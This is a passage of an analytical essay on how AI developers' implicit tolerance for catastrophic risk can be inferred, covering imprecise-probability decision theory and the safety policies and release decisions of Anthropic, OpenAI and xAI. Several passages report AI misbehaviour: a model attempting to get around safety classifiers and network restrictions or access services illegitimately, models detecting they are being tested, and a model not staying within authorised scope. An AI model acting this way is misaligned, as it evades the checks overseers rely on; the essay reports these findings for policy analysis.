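The same decision on the same evidence therefore supports conclusions that differ by a factor of 1,000. If a company releases a model with an upper risk estimate of 1 in 1,000, a critic may accuse it of finding a 1 in 1,000 risk acceptable. That conclusion follows if the company uses the worst-case rule. If it uses a permissive rule such as maximality, it could have released the model even if it would refuse a known risk of 1 in 5,000.

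A company can also exploit this ambiguity by telling investors that release was permissible because some reasonable estimates are tiny, and telling regulators that it takes the worst estimates seriously, without saying which estimates would stop a release.

Permissive rules also make it harder to infer a developer's risk tolerance by comparing its releases with its refusals. A developer that releases one model and shelves another with the same risk and benefits is inconsistent if it uses single estimates. But if the risk is a range, a permissive rule could allow both decisions without any change in the developer's views, and they would show only that its tolerance lies somewhere between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000.

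### When the benefit is a range too

The example so far assumes the developer knows that the benefits are worth 800,000 lives, but that figure is at least as hard to defend as the risk estimate. If the developer can say only that the benefits are worth between 80,000 and 8 million lives, the break-even probability also becomes a range, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

More thought may not narrow the range. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich (2021) argues that someone who lacks experience of an outcome may be unable to value it precisely however long she reflects, just as someone who lacks evidence may be unable to give a precise probability. Nobody has experienced the world that a much more capable model would bring about, so developers may be unable to value it precisely. Weirich represents a person by a set of pairs, each with one assignment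 of probabilities and one of values, and permits any option that has the highest expected value on at least one pair.

Imprecise values weaken step 4 more than imprecise probabilities do. The developer with a fixed benefit had a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 but didn't know whether the model's risk was within it. If the benefit is a range, the developer has no single tolerance, even when it knows the risk exactly. At a known risk of 1 in 10,000, releasing the model has an expected net loss of about 720,000 lives if the benefit is at the bottom of its range, and an expected net gain of about 7.2 million if the benefit is at the top. Under Weirich's rule, the developer may either release the model or hold it back.

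Pairs also preserve connections between risk and benefit that separate ranges would lose. If the developer combines every risk with every benefit, the expected value of release runs from about −7.9 million lives to +8 million. But both may depend on how capable the model turns out to be, so that a small benefit goes with a small risk and a large benefit with a large one. Release is then worth about +72,000 lives if the risk is 1 in 1 million and the benefit is 80,000 lives, and about −8,000 lives if the risk is 1 in 1,000 and the benefit is 8 million. The developer is still uncertain, but much less is at stake than if the ranges were separate.

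### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no perfectly rational person has an imprecise credence, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on one. Suppose a perfectly rational person's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows that someone is about to offer her two bets, one right after the other.

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
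- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The expected value of Bet A runs from +$12.50 at the low end of her range to −$5 at the high end, and Bet B's runs from −$7.50 to +$10. A permissive rule therefore lets her refuse both bets, one after the other. But accepting both would have gained her $5 whatever the weather. Someone with a single probability of rain never refuses both, because she wants Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

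The two models from earlier produce the same problem, even though nobody offers developers matching bets on extinction. The expected value of releasing the smaller model runs from about +796,000 lives to −3.2 million, so a permissive rule lets the developer shelve it in March. The rule also lets the developer release the larger model in June, so a regulator who looked at each decision separately would find nothing wrong with either. Yet releasing only the smaller model would have brought the same benefits at half the risk, and would have been better by between 4,000 and 4 million lives.

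The obvious remedy is a stricter rule, such as always using the midpoint of the developer's range, but Elga objects that using the midpoint defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence about rain doesn't justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. The weighted rule faces the same objection, since someone can always ask why the worst case should get a weight of 10% rather than 12%.

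Another remedy is to let each decision narrow the range. After refusing Bet A, the person would raise her probability of rain to between 60% and 80%, and would then accept Bet B. Elga replies that refusing the bet taught her nothing about the weather. On this proposal, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho. The same practice would be even worse in a company, where staff would become more confident that a model was safe simply because they had released it.

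She could also keep her beliefs unchanged and plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money, in two cases. In one, she has already refused Bet A when she is offered Bet B. In the other, she has only ever heard of Bet B. Since Bet B has the same consequences for her in both cases, Elga thinks she can't be rationally required to accept it in one and allowed to refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to a rule under which refusing both bets is irrational but neither refusal is irrational by itself.

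This objection is weaker against companies than against Sally. Elga stipulates that Sally doesn't mind breaking her plans. A developer that breaks a published plan may face lawsuits, resignations or a loss of trust, so the consequences of releasing the larger model depend on what the developer did and said in March.

### Replies and their costs

Some defenders of imprecise credences accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and remarked that cowards may be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a further defence by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who point out that similar reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.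 This reply is harder to accept when the stakes are 4 million lives instead of $5.

Chandler argues instead that Elga hasn't shown that imprecise credences conflict with his principle. The worst-case rule doesn't let a person who thinks ahead refuse both bets. She knows that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because that turns an uncertain result into a certain gain of $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, whose worst expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. So she accepts Bet A. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made the same point, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the worst-case rule escapes his criticisms, but added that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

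In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Sarah Moss compares people with imprecise credences to people in moral dilemmas, and argues that decisions made over time are evidence for imprecise credences, not against them. For Moss, someone with imprecise credences about rain acts by identifying with one of the probability functions in their set. If they identify with the same function for both bets, they will accept at least one of them, but their evidence doesn't determine which function to identify with. If a developer acts this way, it creates the number behind its decision only when it decides, so an outsider who later infers that number hasn't discovered something the developer was hiding beforehand.

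Rinard replies in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) by using a standard treatment of vague words. A man who gradually loses all his hair definitely becomes bald at some point, though there may be no fact about which lost hair made him bald. Similarly, an action is definitely permissible if every probability function in the set permits it, but if only some do, there may be no fact about whether it is permissible. On every function, at least one of the two refusals is a mistake, so someone who refuses both bets has definitely made a mistake, though there may be no fact about which refusal was the mistake.

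The same reasoning applies to the two models. If the smaller model's risk is below 1 in 10,000, the developer was wrong to shelve it, and if it is above 1 in 20,000, the developer was wrong to release the larger one. At least one of these is true on every function, so the pair of decisions is definitely wrong. But if the developer is deciding only about the larger model, Rinard's approach gives no definite answer, so neither the developer nor its critics can honestly claim that release is permissible or that it isn't. Seamus Bradley has argued that Moss's and Rinard's theories both struggle with a version of Ellsberg's urn, which is one of the cases that make ranges attractive.

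### Evidence that widens the range

The other standard objection concerns learning. Roger White imagines a fair coin and a claim, X, about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 1/2. Then the coin lands with "X" facing up.

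The coin has now landed heads if X is true, and tails if X is false. So your probability of heads must equal your probability of X, which runs from 0 to 1. Your probability of heads would have spread to the same range if the coin had landed with "not X" facing up. Philosophers call this spreading dilation. You started with an exact probability of 1/2 and knew in advance that you would lose it whichever way the coin landed.

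White considers this absurd, because the label seems to be no evidence of whether the coin landed heads. He also appeals to the Reflection Principle, according to which you should already believe what you expect to believe after learning more. It implies that your probability of heads should have been the whole range from 0 to 1 before the toss, even though you knew the coin was fair.

Joyce answers that the label is relevant on every function except the one that gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Seeing "X" is strong evidence of heads on a function that makes X very likely, and strong evidence of tails on one that makes X very unlikely. You don't know which function is right, so you don't know whether the label favors heads or tails. Each function obeys the Reflection Principle by itself, even if the range as a whole seems not to. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection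 Principle* that combining Joyce's account with the principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. He concludes that defenders of the account must either find a good reason to reject the principle or admit that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

Dilation also explains why the worst-case rule can make people pay to avoid information. Suppose that before White's coin lands, someone offers you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. With a probability of 1/2, the bet has an expected value of $2.50, so you want it. If you see the label first, the bet's worst expected value drops to −$10 and you refuse it. You would therefore do better, by your own standards, if you paid someone a dollar to cover the coin until you had placed the bet.

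An artificial example shows what this could mean for a developer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 4 chance of containing a flaw that would give it a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone, and is harmless otherwise. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000, and the expected value of releasing the model is about 400,000 lives. The developer could first test for the flaw, but the test is either always right or always wrong, and nobody has any idea which. Whatever the result, the probability of the flaw then ranges from 0 to 1, and the risk ranges from zero to 1 in 5,000. The worst expected value of release becomes about −800,000 lives, so a developer that follows the worst-case rule would not release the model. If it expects this and wants to release the model, it has a reason not to run the test.

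Real tests are rarely this perverse, but developers do get results they don't know how to interpret. A model that refuses every dangerous request during a test might be safe, or it might have detected that it was being tested. A regulator that imposed the worst-case rule would also need to require testing, because the rule alone could reward developers for not testing.

### The bounds that remain

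Even if Elga is right, his conclusion is about perfectly rational agents. It would give a developer with a range a reason to choose a single probability, but it wouldn't show that any actual developer already had one. He also allows that two people with the same evidence could rationally have different probabilities, so one developer could choose 1 in 1 million and another 1 in 1,000.

A developer without a single number can still have limits, so the implicit risk tolerance argument is easier to defend than this suggests. The developer whose benefits were worth between 80,000 and 8 million lives has two. If its whole range of risk estimates lies below 1 in 100,000, release has the higher expected value on every combination of probability and value it takes seriously. If the whole range lies above 1 in 1,000, holding back has the higher expected value on every such combination. The developer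 could state both limits, and they are as definite as any single tolerance.

When the estimated probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, whether to go ahead depends on the developer's decision rule, which it could also state. A company that goes ahead only if its upper estimate is below 1 in 100,000 makes a very different promise from one that goes ahead whenever its lower estimate is below 1 in 1,000, even if their staff agree about every probability and benefit. A company that released a model when even its lowest estimate was above 1 in 1,000 couldn't defend the decision by citing uncertainty about the risk.

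## Reading company policies and release decisions for the limits they imply

According to step 5, a developer that states no tolerance is hiding a choice. But developers publish a good deal about catastrophe. A reader can look there for the harm a developer has in mind, the word or number that sets its limit, and its estimate of the risk, and then compare these with what the developer released. Three policies set their limits as follows.

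| Policy | Harm it names | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats, or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | A "strong argument" that the harm will not become significantly more likely |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Scores on two tests of the model |

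The harms for OpenAI and xAI are as Stelling and colleagues report them. These harms differ so much in size that tolerating the same probability of each would mean accepting very different numbers of expected deaths. A 1% chance of 100 deaths is one expected death, while a 1% chance of extinction is 80 million. Only xAI's limit contains numbers, and they aren't probabilities of the harm.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

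Until February 2026, Anthropic's limit was absolute, at least in form. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels", but gives no figure for those levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite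 concedes that the old policy was easy to read as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another company developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The rewrite made this exception to the old pledge its starting point.

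Outsiders can't tell from the new policy, or from a release under it, whether Anthropic's tolerance for risk went up. Suppose a rival's models create a 2% chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's next model would add 0.5 percentage points. A company that capped the risk from its own models at 0.1% would have to stop, but under the new policy Anthropic might release the model. If Anthropic believes that staying at the frontier would cut the rival's risk to 1%, it would expect the total to fall from 2% to 1.5%, and even a company that tolerated no increase in risk would release the model. If it believes its presence makes no difference to the rival, it would expect the total to rise to 2.5%, and releasing the model would mean accepting the extra 0.5 points.

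So the outsider needs Anthropic's estimate of what would happen if it held back, and the policy goes some way towards providing it. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high risk overall, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and in either case the people deciding don't have to state a probability.

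In the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such a model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or has dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second case is when all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

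These promises confirm the objection of Fischhoff and colleagues that people accept options, not risks. Under its policy, Anthropic could hold a model back in March because it is well ahead, then release the same model in June, at the same risk, because a rival has caught up. No single figure could therefore describe the level of risk at which Anthropic would hold a model back, though a set of figures, one for each competitive situation, might.

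### What the wording permits

For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that small groups "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard limits marginal risk, but "significantly" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase. If the yearly chance that such a group kills a million people rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000, the relative increase is 50%, which sounds significant, but the absolute increase is only 1 in 200,000, or five expected deaths a year, which many people would call negligible for a technology used by hundreds of millions.

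Even a reader who knew exactly what "significantly" meant would also need to know how much doubt a "strong argument" allows. Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure that the increase is no more than 1 in 200,000, but there is a 5% chance that its safeguards fail and the increase is 1 in 1,000. That 5% chance alone adds about 1 in 20,000 to the overall risk, which is ten times the 1 in 200,000 bound.

The policy sets Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, which makes the risk it accepts easier to infer. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security at about the second-highest of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones, known as ASL-3, to a wider range of uses. It says it expects to meet its own recommendation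 for weapons that already exist, but doesn't say this for new ones. It is fair to infer that Anthropic is prepared to run a higher risk from these models than it thinks the industry should, though the policy gives no number for either risk.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of these models. In February the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model must be able to replace the scarce world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The first change leaves more capable models outside the definition and the second extends it to smaller disasters, so it isn't clear whether the permitted risk went up or down.

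The threshold for automated AI research has changed too. In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. This threshold defines "highly capable", so it also determines when the promises to delay apply.

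A company might raise a capability threshold because it will accept more risk, or because it has decided that the capability is less dangerous than it thought. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes with reasons, which is more than many companies do. But readers can't tell from the log which explanation is right without an estimate of the risk below and above the old threshold.

### From "very low" to "low"

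Anthropic publishes risk estimates for its models in words rather than numbers. Its "alignment risk" rating covers harm that a model causes by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined the danger as autonomous actions "that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes".

| Model | Date of release or report | Alignment risk, according to Anthropic |
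|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | "Very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | "Very low" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | "Low" |

Anthropic released all four. If "low" means a higher risk than "very low", Anthropic tolerates at least as much risk of this harm as it believed Opus 5.5 posed. But "low" might mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and without a refusal to release a model, we can't put an upper bound on that tolerance.

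The labels are also so broad that risk can rise through several releases without changing the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 gives the model the same rating as its predecessors while saying that the risk has risen. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, that model's system card likewise calls the risk very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. When the rating does change, a reader can't tell whether the latest model raised the risk a lot or only slightly, from just below the threshold.

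Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates chemical and biological weapons separately, and calls the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible" with the safeguards in place. So Anthropic had already released a model with a "low" rating for one kind of catastrophe two months before Opus 5.5 received that rating for another. It is unknown whether the two ratings mean the same probability. Even if they do, the probability of contributing to a later catastrophe is different from the probability of the catastrophe itself. For example, a 1% chance of sabotage that raised the probability of extinction by ten percentage points would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of extinction.

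The system card reports that when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked contained attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and not pursuing a goal of its own. To turn this rate of observed misbehaviour into a risk of catastrophe, someone would need to know how often such an attempt could lead to disaster.

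Anthropic gave Opus 5 its "very low" rating partly because it had already judged the alignment risk of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to be very low, and found nothing more worrying in Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises similar reasoning about an earlier release, arguing that the assurance sometimes goes beyond the evidence. Its concerns include models that can tell when they are being tested, and AI judges that closely resemble the models they assess. If the criticism is right, Anthropic may have exposed people to more risk than it believed, but its risk tolerance on the conduct reading would be the same.

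### Hubinger's 10%

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he thinks the risk from existing models is low. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that he was giving his own opinion, not an official estimate. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one.

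Hubinger's 10% chance that everyone will die covers ten years of work by every AI developer, including systems far more capable than any that exist. It therefore doesn't show that Anthropic accepted a 10% chance of everyone dying when it released Opus 5. If 100 frontier releases shared a 10% risk equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 950. Hubinger expects most of the danger to come from later systems, so his figure for Opus 5 would presumably be much lower.

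The figure also has no baseline. Hubinger might think the chance of extinction would be 9% if Anthropic closed, or 12% because less careful companies would take its place. In the first case Anthropic adds to the risk, and in the second it reduces it. His post is compatible with both. He isn't one of the two people who decide on releases under the policy, so even a figure from him for Opus 5 wouldn't show what they believed.

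A better version of the critic's complaint is that each release brings in revenue and experience that help the company build the next model, which a rating of what Opus 5 might do leaves out. A company could rate every model's risk "very low" until it trained the one that killed everybody. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate, the decision that bears on the 10% is whether to keep building towards superintelligence, or instead to stop or try to get everyone to stop. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, described that decision similarly. According to Outlook India, he said people there understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it themselves "despite the risk".

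On the conduct reading, someone at Anthropic who agrees with Hubinger and chooses to continue accepts a chance of extinction above 10%, though they may think continuing is safer than the alternative. That is a serious risk to accept, and it doesn't appear in the ratings of individual models. But it would be a mistake to write 10% into the policy as the company's limit for its next release.

### One OpenAI model released and another shelved

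OpenAI seems to offer an example of a developer refusing to release a model, which Anthropic's releases don't. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its policy. It began releasing the model in September but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

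The two decisions don't show that OpenAI's tolerance lies between the two risks, because that inference requires both decisions to concern the same harm, with similar benefits and alternatives. The Critical level concerns what people could do with Astra's hacking skills, while the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned what the model might do without permission. OpenAI could consider the second danger smaller and still refuse to release the model, because a company can keep hacking tools from most customers, but a model that oversteps its instructions may do so even for an honest customer.

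The benefits differ as well, because with GPT-6 Astra already on sale, the public would miss only the successor's improvements over it if OpenAI shelved the successor. The successor's break-even probability could therefore be much lower, and OpenAI could release the first model and shelve the second without being inconsistent, even if both carried the same risk.

A comparison within the first release looks more promising because the model, the date and the kind of harm are all the same. OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a few testers and withheld them from everyone else. This implies that the risk of restricted access was within OpenAI's tolerance, but not that the risk of open access was above it. OpenAI may have preferred the restricted release because it kept most of the benefit at much less risk, and might still have accepted open access if the only alternative had been to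 shelve the model.

Even a perfect pair would bracket the limit without putting figures on it, because OpenAI hasn't said how likely it thought severe harm was in either case. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that OpenAI's 2025 policy defined severe harm but included no acceptable probability for it.

In practice, OpenAI's stopping point depends on safeguards as well as on whether a model reaches "Critical", as Campos and colleagues would expect, even though its 2025 policy included a commitment to halt further development at that level. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI had described the security it required in detail at the High level, but not at the Critical level. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, if the report is right about the reason, is good evidence for step 3, because a safety finding made OpenAI hold back a model it had planned to sell. It is much weaker evidence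 that OpenAI based the decision on a level of risk, because a test result can stop a release without anyone estimating the chance of catastrophe.

### Numbers that are not risks

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a ceiling of less than 1 in 20 on the share of restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, that a model answers. For loss of control, it requires a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

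Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe, and deriving one from either would be a big step. Stelling and colleagues credit xAI with publishing a model of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, with five critical steps. Suppose an attacker needs one answer at each step, and every request has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through. An attacker who can ask only once per step has about a 1 in 3 million chance of getting all five answers. With 45 requests per step, the chance of getting each answer rises to about 90%, and the chance of getting all five to about 59%.

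Real refusals aren't independent, and an answer may be wrong or useless, so neither result is a forecast. But either could fit a model that just meets xAI's ceiling, depending on how quickly the company blocks people who keep trying. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try and whether they can carry out the work in a laboratory.

The dishonesty ceiling is even harder to interpret. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass, but this doesn't mean xAI would accept a 49% chance of losing control of it, or even that the model would lie half the time in ordinary use, since the test puts it under pressure. Nobody has shown how a score on MASK relates to the chance that a model escapes human control, so we can't convert the ceiling into a limit on that chance. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI hadn't defined a tolerance for loss of control.

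xAI's conduct also makes its written limits less informative. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of its policy included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, dropped them. The draft wasn't a promise, and xAI may have had good reasons to think the thresholds were badly chosen. But within months it was clear that they did not mark the point at which xAI would stop.

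### Twelve companies, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and others reviewed the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

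Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Within that score, eight of the twelve companies got at least 25% for describing in words what they want to avoid. Meta got 75% because it lists specific catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk. No company got more than 10% for combining severity with probability, and almost none got anything for explaining how they chose a tolerance, for example by consulting the public. Google DeepMind said its thresholds for misalignment are exploratory, so it doesn't attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

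Companies usually name the disaster without saying what probability of it they would accept. The researchers studied only documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less in private than it writes down. They didn't assess the quality of the commitments. Some of them had designed the standard they used to judge the policies, and SaferAI helped write one of those policies, for the Emirati company G42. Readers who think numeric limits are a bad idea have no reason to worry when a policy scores low for lacking one.

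Some of the researchers' judgements are debatable. They say no company gives a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get round them, but xAI's 1 in 20 appears to be one. Their scores for Anthropic also predate version 3 of its policy. The main result doesn't depend on how generously the policies are scored, though, because readers can check whether a policy gives a probability for the harm it names, and Anthropic's newest version still doesn't.

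This supports only part of step 5. The policies don't disclose a tolerance, but that doesn't show whether a company has chosen one and kept it private or has never chosen one. The lack of any account of how companies set their tolerances fits with their never having chosen one at least as well as with their keeping it private.

### The European code

Companies can use the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also justify why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, leave a margin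 for error, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

The code allows companies to include risk estimates in their tiers but doesn't require it. A signatory can therefore comply with a list of capabilities and safeguards, much like the policies that SaferAI criticised in 2024 for hiding the choice of tolerance. The duty to justify the tiers is more demanding. If a company tells the EU's AI Office that a model in the second tier is acceptable, it can expect the office to ask the question that Person A put to Person B, and it would be awkward for the company to reply that it has no estimate.

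The public may not see the answers, since the code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for the EU code and California's law on frontier AI, so its scaling policy isn't the only relevant document. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", a court has very little to measure its conduct against.

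## Deciding whether to publish a number, and in what form

According to step 6, developers should state their limit as a number. This doesn't follow from step 5 without a premise about why the company owes outsiders that number. A number is still attractive because outsiders might catch a company breaking a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000, which nobody can do if the company only promises to keep risk "acceptable".

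One candidate premise is that anyone who knowingly exposes other people to a chance of death, without asking them, owes them a standard by which they can judge the decision and object to it. This premise doesn't depend on step 4, because it requires a company's directors to choose a highest acceptable risk even if they have never had one in mind. It doesn't require a number. A company can state a standard in words, so the case for a number depends on what people could do with it.

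### What people could do with a number

Publishing both a risk limit and a risk estimate helps a company and its critics see what they disagree about. If the company says only that the risk from its new model is acceptable, and two critics object, neither side can tell whether the dispute is over the estimate or the limit. Suppose the company instead publishes a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an estimate of 1 in 50,000 for an event that kills a million people. One critic replies that the estimate should be 1 in 1,000 and points to a test the company ignored. The other accepts the estimate but thinks the limit should be 1 in 1 million. If the company had published only the limit, the first critic would have had no estimate to dispute.

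In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer think companies should publish an estimate even if it is little more than a guess. They write that sound engineering requires you to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess", and then to update it. They expect critics to say that the numbers are wrong, and answer that this is largely the point. In their view, even a guess at the order of magnitude is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different conduct from a 2% or a 0.2% chance.

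Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy of March 2025 as an example of what a company can leave out when it publishes no numbers. The policy excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the danger well enough. They think a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have been a good reason to exclude these models, but a lack of understanding was not. They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how often their tests give false alarms or miss real dangers, the residual risk they would accept, and an explanation of each figure.

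Collman and colleagues also believe that an honest accounting would show the risks to be unacceptable and discourage investors, so a company may suspect that they want the numbers mainly to stop it. That would be a poor reason to refuse to publish if the company has evidence that its risk is low, because publishing the evidence is the best way to answer them. A better reason is that a company that honestly publishes a risk of 1 in 100 may lose business to a rival that publishes nothing. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring figures from everyone. If the numbers aren't made public, Collman and colleagues would settle for closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to halt the work.

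Stating a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count this among the advantages of risk thresholds, along with a better chance that somebody acts on the estimates. But a company that can't change the limit will be tempted to lower its estimate instead. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having each assessor judge only one step of a disaster. In a biological attack, for instance, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. Assessors would then find it hard to aim for a total just under the limit.

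### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

All of this assumes that estimates are worth arguing about. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think estimates of extinction risk from AI are not, at least when governments use them. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to look at similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of other drivers, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent AI to be used this way. Another way is to reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often larger ones should occur. Extinction by AI depends on technical progress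 and on how governments behave, and there is no comparable theory of either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record shows very little about how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%, including for events with a probability of 1 in 1 million. On one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better, and on another about a trillion.

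Estimates also vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

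When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026, they added that they generally favour quantitative forecasts and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead people. They complain that people who hear a probability of extinction assume it comes from a validated method, as most published forecasts do.

This objection applies to estimates, whereas a limit is a value judgement. If a society decides to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster, no data could validate that decision. But if nobody can tell whether a model's risk is above or below 1 in 10,000, the limit doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

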